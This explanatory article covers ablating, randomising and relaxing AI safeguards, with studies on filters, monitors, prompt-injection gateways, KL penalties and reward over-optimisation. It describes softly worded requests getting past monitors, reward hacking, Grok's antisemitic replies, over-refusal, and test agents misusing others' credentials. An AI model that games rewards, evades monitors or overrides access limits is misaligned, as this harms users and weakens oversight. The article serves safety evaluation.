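# Measuring the value of AI safeguards by ablating, randomising or relaxing them

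## What taking a safeguard away can show

An AI safeguard is any constraint meant to prevent harm from an AI system. Examples include a penalty that developers apply during training, a filter that screens what users ask, and a rule that an employee must approve a payment before an automated assistant can send it. Developers usually put several safeguards on one system, and each has some drawback, even if it only blocks some useful answers. It is hard to judge whether a safeguard is worth its drawbacks by watching it work, because the harms it prevents leave no record. Researchers therefore remove the safeguard, withhold it at random or loosen it, and compare the outcome with that of the unchanged system, as engineers and medical researchers have long done with components and treatments.

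### How developers build a language model, and where safeguards act

Most of these experiments concern language models, programs that take in text and produce text in reply. Developers set up a large network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and run a procedure that changes them until the network does well on examples, rather than writing the model's rules by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, divides the work into stages. Developers first collect and clean the training data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, the model learns the patterns in this data and gains a broad knowledge of language and facts. Post-training then shapes how the model answers. Developers show it examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). They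 also score answers the model produces and adjust the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely (reinforcement learning). At deployment, the developer combines the model with other software and opens the whole system to users. For example, ChatGPT is a system that OpenAI built around the model GPT-5. Some systems, called agents, also give the model tools so that it can run code or browse the web with little supervision.

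Safeguards can act at every one of these points. A data filter removes documents from the training set, such as laboratory instructions for growing dangerous viruses, so that the model never learns from them. Such filters are expensive to run on datasets of this size, make mistakes, and can lower the quality of the remaining data.

Other safeguards belong to the training objective, the quantity that training tries to raise or lower. In reinforcement learning, the score is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what the developers want, and it often comes from human ratings. A model can learn to raise the score in ways that don't serve the developers, such as flattering the rater, which is called reward hacking. A common countermeasure is the KL penalty, which lowers the score as the model drifts further from the model it started as. Post-training also teaches a model to refuse harmful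 requests.

A classifier, by contrast, is a separate model that reads requests or answers and flags or blocks those it classifies as harmful. A refusal and a block may look alike to the user, but an experimenter has to treat them differently. Refusals are trained into the model's weights, so removing them means altering the model, whereas an operator can simply switch a classifier off. If a developer publishes the weights, the classifiers need not come with them, and users can train the refusals away.

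Agents can be given limits on tools and network access. The strictest is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the model's actions from reaching the outside world. The last kind of safeguard is human approval, which suits rare, serious decisions but is unworkable for a chat service with millions of users. Human reviewers also tend to trust automated systems too much, so requiring their approval may be less effective than it appears.

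### What a safeguard is worth

The value of a safeguard is the harm it prevents minus what it costs. Both parts are differences between two states of the world, one with the safeguard on and one with it off:

$$V = (H_{\text{off}} - H_{\text{on}}) - (C_{\text{on}} - C_{\text{off}})$$

Here H is the harm over some period and C is everything else that people lose: harmless requests that go unanswered, abilities that training removed, money, and side effects such as users leaving for a less careful product. To subtract one from the other, somebody has to put them on a common scale, which requires a judgement that can't be derived from experiments.

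In any given case, we can observe what happens with the safeguard or without it, but not both. The counterfactual is what would have happened if the safeguard had been set differently and everything else had been the same. Statisticians write Y(a) for the outcome that would follow from action a, so the effect of choosing a over a′ is Y(a) − Y(a′). *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this notation to define harm to an individual. Even if a is the better action on average, it harms any person for whom Y(a) − Y(a′) is negative. Similarly, a safeguard with high average value can leave some people worse off, such as a nurse whose question about overdoses a filter wrongly flags as a threat.

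An invented example shows why the number of blocked requests is a bad substitute for V. Suppose a chat service's classifier blocks 1,000 requests a day, and reviewers find that 900 were harmless (false positives) and 100 were harmful. Without the classifier, the model would have refused 70 of the harmful requests. In 12 more cases its answer would have been too vague or too wrong to use, and in another 10 the person found the same information elsewhere within the hour. The classifier therefore prevented harm in 8 of the 1,000 cases.

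If each false positive is a loss of 0.2 units and running the classifier is a loss of 20 units a day, the total loss is 200 units a day. If each prevented harm is worth 50 units, the classifier prevents 400 units of harm a day and its net value is +200. At 20 units per harm, its net value is −40. The break-even point is 25 units per harm, and the record of blocks doesn't show whether the service is above or below it. If a new version of the model refuses 95 of the 100 harmful requests unaided and the remaining 5 turn out as before, the classifier prevents only a little over one harm a day. Even at 50 units per harm, its net value falls to about −133, although the record still shows 1,000 blocks. The number of blocks can also understate the classifier's value, because people who know about a filter may never send the requests it would have stopped.

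The overlap between classifier and refusal in this example also appears in tests of real monitors. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested seven monitors placed in front of a language model and found that every one caught requests the model would refuse more often than requests it would answer. Bluntly worded requests trigger both the monitor and the model's refusal, and softly worded ones tend to get past both. A monitor's score on a list of harmful prompts therefore overstates how much protection it adds to the model's own refusals.

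A safeguard also prevents little if the model could not have done the harm without it. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) shows this with four models that newer ones have long since replaced. The researchers tested each model's knowledge of hazardous chemistry with questions mild enough not to trigger its safeguards, then measured how often it complied when the questions were reworded as realistic dangerous requests. OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro both complied less than 15 percent of the time. But o1 had answered 70 to 75 percent of the knowledge questions correctly and Gemini 1.5 Pro only about 45 percent, so o1's refusals withheld a good deal more knowledge. GPT-4o had about as much knowledge as o1 and complied half the time. The knowledge test is only a stand-in for testing models without safeguards, which the researchers had no access to, but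 it is enough to show that models with equal compliance rates can differ in how much harm they could do without safeguards.

The usual complaint about safeguards is over-refusal. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that declines to discuss historical violence in a lesson. It describes the developer's problem as making the model as helpful as possible while keeping its expected safety score above a threshold. The developer then doesn't have to weigh harm against helpfulness for each request, but whoever picks the threshold still has to know how much helpfulness a stricter one would sacrifice and how much harm it would prevent.

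Asking developers, users or the model itself gives only limited evidence of what a safeguard contributes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the public knows little about how the most advanced models are safeguarded, and Bowen and colleagues found in 2025 that most developers published tests either with safeguards or without them, rarely both. Developers may not know how much their safeguards contribute either. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that some developers have begun exploring how to convert safeguard tests into estimates of remaining risk, and the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found it hard to collect systematic data on how well safeguards work. Users can report a wrongful block, but a person whom a safeguard saved from fraud does not know it. Some safeguards are also hard for users to see. Willison (2026), in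 *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the developer Anthropic on a measure that makes its model Claude Fable 5 less effective at helping to build frontier language models. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, had four models predict whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, then put the requests to them afresh. The predictions were right 80 to 96 percent of the time overall, but only 56 to 79 percent of the time where a model's behaviour varied, which is where an experimenter most needs the answer. A model's opinion of its constraints is even less reliable evidence, because training shaped the opinion too. Claude Mythos Preview raised this objection in all 25 of its answers when Anthropic asked whether it endorsed the document that sets out its intended values, according to the online summary *Claude’s Constitution*.

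### Ablating, randomising and relaxing

Experimenters can use three basic designs to estimate what would happen without a safeguard. The designs differ in how much of the safeguard is removed and who bears the risk in the meantime.

To ablate a safeguard is to remove it entirely while holding the rest of the system fixed. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) compares models that have both a training-data filter and a second defence with models that have only the filter. Ablation gives the clearest view of what a component does, and it may be the only practical option for safeguards built into the weights, since a developer cannot easily train a different model for each user. However, it measures a component's contribution with everything else still in place, so if two safeguards overlap, removing either one can look harmless. *Masked Erosion* (2026) examines this problem in detail. Researchers normally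 run ablations in a laboratory on prepared prompts, so the public is not directly exposed. The danger comes from what the unprotected model can access during the test and from the model file, which somebody could copy or steal afterwards. A laboratory test also provides little evidence about what real users would have asked or what they would have done with the answers.

Randomising addresses that gap. The operator withholds the safeguard from a holdout, a randomly chosen share of users or items, and compares them with the rest. A company might switch off its classifier for 1 percent of accounts and count the complaints, abuse reports and cancelled subscriptions in each group. Because the holdout is chosen at random, the two groups are alike on average in every other respect, so a difference in outcomes larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the safeguard. The comparison also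 captures behaviour that no prepared set of prompts can imitate, such as people rewording a blocked request or giving up and going elsewhere. However, withholding the safeguard puts real people at risk, including third parties whom users in the holdout might harm and who never signed up for the service. Rare harms also take a long time to measure. In the invented service above, a holdout of 1 percent would receive about 1,000 requests a day and produce one additional harm every twelve or thirteen days. False positives, at nine a day, would show up far sooner, so an experiment that ended too early could easily give a good estimate of them and almost no information about the harm the safeguard prevents.

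Relaxing a safeguard means weakening it without removing it, by raising the score at which a filter blocks or by checking fewer cases. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports that loosening one filter's threshold let the model answer more harmful prompts and reduced refusals of legitimate ones. Relaxing a safeguard helps with the decision operators face more often, which is how strict to make a safeguard they intend to keep. It also limits exposure to harm, because the only additional requests that get through are those scoring between the old threshold and the new one. How harmful those requests are depends on the traffic. In the same study, the model answered almost none of the prompts in one standard harmful set over a wide range of thresholds, because the filter rated nearly all of them harmful with high confidence. The answer rate rose substantially on a second set, which the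 filter scored less confidently.

A small step can also be misleading. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses marginal risk, the risk that releasing a model's weights adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose, and warns that a series of increases, each acceptable by itself, can add up to a large one. The same applies to a filter that its operator loosens a little every month, if each test compares the new setting only with the previous one. A mild result near the present setting also doesn't show what would happen with the filter off, because the requests the filter blocks with most confidence have never got through.

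## Setting up the comparison when several safeguards work together

Overlapping safeguards can hide each other's effects, so experimenters have to decide before the first run exactly what to switch off, what to put in its place and which combinations to compare.

### What to decide before the first run

The part under test should be small enough that a change in the results can be traced to one cause. For instance, many developers put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before every conversation. If the prompt forbids both malware and medical advice, deleting all of it shows the effect of the whole prompt but not which ban mattered.

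The next decision is what, if anything, replaces the safeguard. Removing a safeguard also frees the space or time it took up, which can affect the result. In one test environment in *Masked Erosion*, an agent clears out stale entries in a simulated operations service under four written safeguards, one of which tells it to ask the owner before deleting anything. With three steps allowed per task, the agent completed 30 percent of the harmless tasks under all four safeguards and 100 percent under none. The difference disappeared when the agent was allowed a fourth step, because the checks had been using up steps it needed for the task. An experimenter can separate this effect from that of the rule itself by using a dummy, such as neutral text as long as the deleted instruction or an idle step in place of a check. If the operator is choosing between a strict filter and a looser one, or between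 an old classifier and its successor, the right replacement is the alternative being considered.

Removing a filter that handles only part of the traffic can mean several things, because the system must still do something with that part. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) studies a gateway that screens text for prompt injection, meaning instructions that an attacker plants in material an agent will read. Fixed rules and other lightweight checks settle the clear cases, and a classifier judges the borderline ones, which made up 7,453 of the 25,000 test prompts. Switching off the classifier changed 674 of the gateway's decisions when the borderline prompts continued as if allowed, 135 when they were left unresolved, and 12 when the gateway followed its own procedure for a missing classifier, which treats those prompts as malicious.

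The researchers then left the classifier in place and overwrote its answers, first with "malicious" every time and then with "harmless". The results differed on only 152 prompts, all of them attacks. The gateway blocked the other borderline prompts whatever the classifier answered, so even a perfect classifier could not have unblocked any legitimate requests. A much stronger classifier made almost no difference. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş surveyed 19 layered defences, 16 of which had been evaluated by removing or isolating parts to measure their contributions. Only one evaluation fully stated what happened to the requests that the removed part would have handled.

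Only the safeguards should differ between runs, and this needs checking. *The Price of Safety* (2026), a test of defences for agents' memories, kept the model, questions and grader fixed and gave each run its own storage, so that nothing one run blocked could affect another. When the study stacked four defences, one component lost access to the memory and failed on every question. The program crashed, which revealed the fault, but a silent failure could have been mistaken for a real result. The model can also change. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, requested one version of Anthropic's Claude Opus and found that a different version had answered 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the change was the version name that Yang had recorded with each call.

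Outcomes need definitions too. Yang tested one set of fixed rules and four language model judges on 560 agent actions that should have been blocked. One judge asked for human review in 47 cases. That judge missed 1.4 percent of the actions if review counts as catching them, and 9.8 percent if it doesn't. Switching between these definitions reversed five of the study's conclusions. The right definition depends on whether someone will actually review those cases in the deployed system. The outcomes should also include how each safeguard handles harmless requests, since one that blocks everything would otherwise score best.

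Finally, the experimenter should say which result would change a decision. A team might agree to drop a filter if doing so lets through fewer than 5 additional harmful requests per 1,000 and restores answers to at least 50 harmless ones. These thresholds also help determine how large the test must be. *Masked Erosion* estimates that telling a harm rate of 0.8 percent from one of 2.5 percent takes about 700 runs of each version. Finding no difference after 50 runs would therefore be very weak evidence that the versions are equally safe.

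The team should write all of this down before anyone sees a result. Otherwise it can choose, perhaps without noticing, the meaning of "off" or the treatment of reviews that gives the answer it hoped for. *Masked Erosion* fixed 177 predictions in advance, with digital fingerprints that would reveal later changes. Of these, 113 held, 49 failed, 9 held in part and 6 could not be scored. Without the list, readers could not have known how many predictions had failed.

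Researchers can depart from their plan if they report the change. Yang had intended to analyse only the most common model version, but this would have discarded about half of the cases that should have been blocked, so he kept them all and reported the change. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) lists each departure from its plan. The date of the plan also matters. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) discloses that its researchers had finished half of the experiment the day before they registered their plan, although they had not yet analysed the data.

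### Removing one, adding one and trying every combination

In a leave-one-out test, the experimenter starts with all the safeguards on and removes one. This suits an operator who is deciding whether to drop that safeguard. An add-one-in test starts with none and adds one, which shows what the safeguard could do if all the others failed. A factorial design tests every combination, which means four for two safeguards and twice as many for each safeguard added.

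Suppose 1,000 harmful requests reach a system with two filters, A and B, and each filter alone catches 90 percent. If their misses are independent, B catches 90 of the 100 requests that A misses, so together they stop 990. Removing A from the pair lets through 90 more requests, while adding A to an unprotected system stops 900. If instead both filters catch the same 900 requests, adding either to an unprotected system still stops 900, but removing either from the pair changes nothing. Someone who ran two leave-one-out tests might then conclude that both filters were useless and switch both off, which would let all 900 requests through.

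The two tests give different results because the safeguards interact, meaning that their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. If v(A) is the number of requests stopped by A alone and v(A and B) is the number stopped by both together, the interaction is v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B). It is −810 when the filters' misses are independent and −900 when the filters catch the same requests. It is positive when safeguards work only together, such as an alarm and a guard who responds to it.

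People who want one number for each safeguard often use the Shapley value. They imagine switching the safeguards on one at a time, note how much each adds when it joins, and average this over all possible orders. For n safeguards,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where S runs over every set of safeguards that leaves out i, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. *Compositional RL* (2026), which uses the formula to divide credit among cooperating models, gives the usual argument for it: no other rule satisfies four reasonable conditions. The shares add up to the total, interchangeable members get equal shares, a member that never changes anything gets nothing, and shares add when two scoring tasks are combined.

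Two filters can be added in only two orders. If their misses are independent, A catches 900 requests when it comes first and 90 more when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 495. If the filters catch the same requests, A adds 900 or nothing, and its value is 450. The two values are similar, but removing A lets through 90 more requests in the first case and none in the second. The table adds a third case, in which each filter catches a different 450 requests.

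| Harmful requests, out of 1,000 | Independent misses | Same requests caught | Different requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stops alone | 900 | 900 | 450 |
| A and B stop together | 990 | 900 | 900 |
| Get through if A is removed from the pair | 90 | 0 | 450 |
| Interaction | −810 | −900 | 0 |
| Shapley value of A | 495 | 450 | 450 |

A is entirely redundant in one of the last two columns and irreplaceable in the other, even though both columns have the same Shapley values and the same total. The Shapley value divides credit fairly, but an operator deciding what to remove needs the separate results.

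A full factorial doubles in size with each added safeguard, so ten safeguards require testing 1,024 combinations. Adding the best safeguard first, then the best remaining one, and so on, takes fewer tests but can miss safeguards that look weak at first and add more to a larger set. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components of an agent (not specifically safeguards) and counted 183 cases in which a component added more to a larger set than to a smaller one. When a full factorial is impractical, a reasonable minimum is to test the full set, the empty set, the full set minus each safeguard in turn, each safeguard alone, and any pairs that seem likely to overlap.

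### How much real safeguards overlap

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) remarks that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". The usual case for layers multiplies their miss rates, as in the example with independent filters. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) illustrates how far this can go with a calculation in which several techniques all fail together only once in ten billion times, provided that their failures are independent. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two filters that see the same request:

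$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_A m_B + \rho\, s_A s_B$$

Here m is a filter's miss rate, s = √(m(1 − m)) is the standard deviation of its misses (counting a miss as 1 and a catch as 0), and ρ is the correlation between the two filters' misses. For two filters that each miss 10 percent, the formula gives 10 + 90ρ joint misses per 1,000 requests. That is 10 if the misses are independent (ρ = 0) and 100 if they coincide (ρ = 1).

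Yang's measurements include pairs of safeguards near independence and pairs far from it. The fixed rules, 174 text patterns, missed 13.4 percent of the actions and one of the judges missed 10.5 percent. Only 1.3 percent got past both, close to the 1.4 percent that multiplication predicts. Two judges also missed 10.5 percent each, but 5.2 percent got past both, compared with a predicted 1.1 percent. The correlation between their misses was about 0.43, which would let through 49 requests in the invented example rather than 10. Judges from different companies overlapped in their misses about as much as judges from the same one. On another team's set of risky shell scripts, pairs combining rules with a judge were only about midway between full overlap and independence. No attacker adapted to the defences in any of these tests, so the results are weak evidence about how the pairs would perform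 against someone who writes requests to get past both safeguards.

A safeguard's accuracy on its own was also a poor guide to what it added to the others. With review counted as a miss, extra patterns for cloud services cut the rules' own miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 percent. But the patterns caught nothing that any set of three judges had missed, so an operator who already ran the judges would have gained nothing from them.

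Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023, and attacked it with a program that kept rewriting its prompts. The attacks succeeded 74 percent of the time with no safeguards and 2 percent with all seven. When the researchers removed only the guard model, their name for a separate classifier, 57 percent succeeded. With the guard model alone, 3 percent succeeded, so the other six safeguards added almost nothing to it against this attack.

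Combining the safeguards added refusals. When each safeguard was tested alone, at least one caused a refusal on 60 of 100 harmless prompts. The combined system refused 83, including 23 for which no safeguard had caused a refusal alone. Two of the safeguards change how the model produces its answer, and the researchers attribute the additional refusals to how these changes affect each other and the remaining safeguards. Adding up the refusals measured for each safeguard separately would have missed these 23.

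The attack program also ran a new search against each set of safeguards, which is the right choice when measuring what a determined attacker would achieve. Replaying the same prompts against every combination isolates the effect of the safeguards, but it gives the attacker no chance to exploit a gap that opens when a safeguard is removed. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *NRT-Bench*, used replay in a simulated nuclear control room run by a team of language-model operators. The same set of guardrails made attacks succeed less often when one model played the operators and more often when another did, so a result for a set of safeguards may not carry over to a new model.

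*Masked Erosion* includes a complete factorial experiment on four written safeguards. It uses the paper's other test environment, where an agent has notes with login details for several apps. In the risky tasks, one note holds another person's working credentials, and the agent does harm if it uses them. One safeguard labels each note with its owner, one makes the agent compare the credentials with the user's own, one makes it check the account after logging in, and one is a general instruction to use only the requester's credentials. The paper reports harm for all 16 combinations with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Harm occurred in about 69 percent of runs with no safeguards and in none with all four.

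| Safeguard | Harm with only this one removed | Harm with only this one on | Shapley value, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner label | 1% | 0% | 23 |
| Credential comparison | 0% | 1% | 22 |
| General caution | 0% | 17% | 16 |
| Account check | 0% | 42% | 8 |

These rates are averages over the study's two sets of tasks, and the Shapley values are calculated from the rates for all 16 combinations. The middle columns show that the owner label and the credential comparison each look dispensable in a leave-one-out test, yet each prevents nearly all the harm by itself. The account check does better than its row suggests, because the study counted the check itself as a use of the other person's account. If the check isn't counted that way, harm with the check alone falls to 5 percent or less.

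An operator who repeatedly acts on leave-one-out results removes the redundancy one safeguard at a time. The researchers simulated this with agents that rewrite their own instructions. In each round the program proposed deleting one safeguard, and in one version it kept the change whenever the agent then solved more tasks. Five of six such runs ended with a set of safeguards that the study classes as unprotected, meaning that harm exceeds 5 percent. When the program checked each new set for harm before accepting it, no run ended unprotected, but five of six ended one deletion away from being so. A stricter rule, which also required harm to stay low after the removal of any one remaining safeguard, kept more safeguards in place.

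Redundancy also depended on the model. The weaker Qwen3-30B relied mostly on the owner label. When the researchers gave it the sets of safeguards left over from these runs, it misused credentials in 89 of 200 runs without the label and in 2 of 200 with the label and at least one other safeguard. A safeguard that looks superfluous with today's model may therefore be necessary with the next one. Components inside a single model can also compensate when researchers delete one of them, as *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes. This complicates tests of protections built into the weights, such as data filtering combined with later training.

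Trying every combination does not help if each test is too small or the measure is faulty. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025) tested 48 settings of a small model, combining four optional safety instructions with three filter modes, on 50 malware prompts each. The "strict" mode blocked answers scoring at least 0.8 for harm and the "mild" mode blocked those scoring at least 0.5, so "strict" should have let more through. Without the safety instructions, "strict" let through 38 percent and "mild" 44 percent, a difference of three prompts, which is well within the range of chance. The same classifier was both filter and grader, and it scored each request together with its answer. It rated 90 percent of well-known attacks as successful even under the mild filter, which suggests that it counted some of the filter's refusals as harm.

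### Which lines made Grok abusive

In July 2025, xAI used ablation to find out why its chatbot Grok had posted antisemitic and pro-Nazi replies on the social network X on July 8, at one point calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), was that a change to the surrounding software at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had brought old instructions back into use. The instructions stayed live for about 16 hours, until xAI took the bot offline at 3:13 p.m. the next day.

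A repost of the full statement, *groks instructies*, lists eleven restored instructions. Some were mundane, such as replying in the language of the post and leaving out links. xAI says it ran "multiple ablations and experiments" on the wording and traced the behaviour to three lines. One described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another was to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the answer. The third was to reply just like a human, be engaging and not repeat what the post had already said. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to prioritise being engaging over its values and to reinforce any views a user had already expressed in a thread, including hate speech. The company deleted all eleven instructions, ran simulations of the posts and threads that had triggered the replies, and added monitoring and checks before release.

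xAI was right to start from real failures and rerun them after the fix. But the statement doesn't report how often Grok was abusive with each line present or absent, or how many replies xAI generated. A chatbot's answers vary between runs, so an abusive reply may fail to reappear after a deletion just by chance. The statement also doesn't mention a control, such as a neutral line of the same length, or specify whether xAI removed lines one at a time or in groups.

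That last detail matters because the lines may have acted in combination. Perhaps Grok became abusive only when it was told both to match the tone of a post and not to worry about offending people. Deleting either line would then have solved the problem, and each would have looked like the sole cause. Or perhaps telling it to match the tone and telling it to reply like a human were each enough to make it abusive. Deleting one line at a time would then have left the problem in place, and neither line would have looked like a cause. A factorial test, which tries every combination of the suspect lines, could distinguish these cases. With the other eight lines fixed, keeping or deleting each of the three suspect lines gives eight combinations. Ten replies to each of 100 recorded threads under every combination would make 8,000 replies, which a company that runs a chatbot could easily generate.

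xAI also described the cause as independent of the underlying language model. Removing lines from the prompt can't establish that unless the company also gives the same lines to other models. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* called the explanation a flimsy excuse and pointed out that the revised prompt still told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. Within a week, xAI had to change its prompts again. As Willison (2025) reported, its newer model Grok 4, when asked for its surname, searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. Rerunning the old threads could not have caught this, because the meme came from the incident itself.

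## Training a model with and without the KL penalty

To measure what a safeguard in the training objective contributes, researchers have to train a second model without it. The KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting from its starting point, is the easiest such safeguard to remove because its strength is a single number that a developer can set to zero. Researchers have run this ablation many times since 2022, but their results differ, largely because they used different kinds of reward and compared the runs at different points in training.

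### From human ratings to a training objective

The penalty is a standard part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), whose usual steps Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) describe in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The developer has a model write several answers to each of many prompts, and people choose the answers they prefer. People can't judge the enormous number of answers that training generates, so the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to imitate their choices. It gives each answer a number r, and training adjusts it until this formula fits the recorded choices as well as possible:

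$$P(\text{answer 1 preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

An answer that scores one point higher than another should win 73 percent of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher should win 88 percent. The language model then answers new prompts, and many rounds of reinforcement learning train it using the reward model's scores.

The reward model's score is a proxy reward, learned from a limited number of comparisons between answers like those the starting model wrote. As training changes the language model's answers, the reward model scores text unlike anything people compared. If longer answers were nearly always better in the comparisons, the reward model may reward length itself, and the language model will keep writing longer answers after the extra length has stopped helping. This is reward hacking, the problem behind the flattering ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in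 2025.

The penalty should keep the model close to answers that the reward model can score accurately. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the objective as

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\bigr)$$

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer and θ stands for the model's weights. The current model, π_θ, gives a probability to each possible answer, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model. The first term is the average proxy reward of the current model's answers. The second is the penalty, and β sets its strength.

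KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\bigr) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\bigl[\ln \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\bigr]$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two models behave identically. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains how developers estimate it. The current model writes an answer, both models compute the probability of that answer, and developers subtract the starting model's log probability from the current model's. If the starting model would write the answer once in 1,000 tries and the current model once in 10, the difference is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, the unit of KL divergence. The difference for a whole answer is the sum of the differences for its tokens, the word fragments in which a model writes.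 A difference of 20 nats over 200 tokens means that each token is, on average, about 10 percent more likely under the current model than under the starting model.

The strength β sets how much drift is acceptable for a given gain in reward. At β = 0.1, a change that raises the average reward by one point is worth making if it adds less than 10 nats of drift. At β = 0.5, the limit is 2 nats.

The name "KL penalty" covers several calculations, so an experimenter should check which one the training program uses. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, worked out how strongly each one pulls the model back toward the reference model. Subtracting the difference between the two models' log-probabilities from the reward works as intended. If a programmer instead adds that difference to the loss (the number that training tries to lower) and lets the software differentiate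 it, the pull averages out to zero, and an ablation would compare two runs that both lack a working penalty.

GRPO, the training method behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, approximates the KL penalty in a way that is accurate only for small changes in an answer's probability. If an answer has become 100 times as likely as it was at the start, the exact penalty pushes its probability back down with a strength of ln 100, about 4.6, while the approximation does so with a strength of 0.99. The approximation is therefore weakest, relative to the exact penalty, on the answers that training has made more likely by the largest factor, which would include any successful hacks.

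### How the true score changes as the model drifts

To learn whether the proxy reward has stopped tracking quality, a researcher needs to know the true quality of the answers at many points in training, and collecting enough human ratings for this is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, without a KL penalty, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

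The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first and then fell, so beyond a certain point further training made the model worse while the measured reward still showed progress. The researchers call this over-optimisation. They found that the gold score followed a simple curve:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

R is the gain over the starting model. The constant a sets how fast the true score rises at first, and b sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The gain peaks where its derivative, a − b − b ln d, is zero, which gives ln d = a/b − 1. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.4, ln d is 1.5, d is about 4.5 and the KL divergence is about 20. The gain returns to zero when ln d = a/b = 2.5, which is a KL of about 148. Beyond that, the model is worse than before training.

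| KL divergence from the start | d | True score, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.52 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.71 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 40 | 6.3 | 1.66 |
| 80 | 8.9 | 1.11 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.00 |
| 200 | 14.1 | −0.84 |

The curve is fairly flat near its peak, so a developer who stops at half or twice the ideal KL loses only 5 to 8 percent of the possible gain. Under the formula, the gain disappears at e², or about 7.4, times the KL of the peak, whatever the values of a and b. These figures are only as reliable as the fit, and Gao and colleagues note that the formula probably fails very close to the starting point.

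Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b, so the language model could drift further before its gold score fell. Training the reward models on more comparisons also helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter language model started with a higher gold score and gained less from training than the smaller one, but its score peaked after almost the same amount of drift.

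The pattern also appears in newer models. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct without an explicit KL penalty and used a separate reward model as the judge. With PPO, the method Gao and colleagues used, the judge's score, averaged over five runs, peaked at a gain of 1.20 and a KL of about 27. With GRPO, it peaked at a gain of 1.27 and a KL of about 39. The proxy scores at those points were 2.35 and 2.80, roughly twice the gains measured by the judge.

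How far a model can usefully drift also depends on how many comparisons the reward model was trained on. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The true gain grew roughly as the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the KL divergence and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By this rule, doubling the number of comparisons justifies only about 0.7 nats of additional drift. The figure doesn't carry over directly to reinforcement learning, because Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted the starting model's answers, which achieves the same gain with less drift.

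### Comparing at equal steps or at equal drift

Gao and colleagues repeated the training with KL penalties of different strengths. At a given KL distance from the starting model, the penalty did not measurably improve the gold (true) score, but it raised the proxy score, which widened the gap between the two. The penalty also made training settle at a smaller KL distance, which had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

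This affects any comparison of two training runs after the same number of steps. Suppose that after 1,000 steps a run without the penalty has reached a KL of 100 and a run with it has reached 25. On the invented curve, their true scores are 0.79 and 1.78, so the penalty appears to have more than doubled the gain. But the unpenalised run also passed through a KL of 25, at about step 500, since Gao and colleagues found that KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps when there is no penalty. A copy of the model saved at that point would also have scored 1.78, with half the computing.

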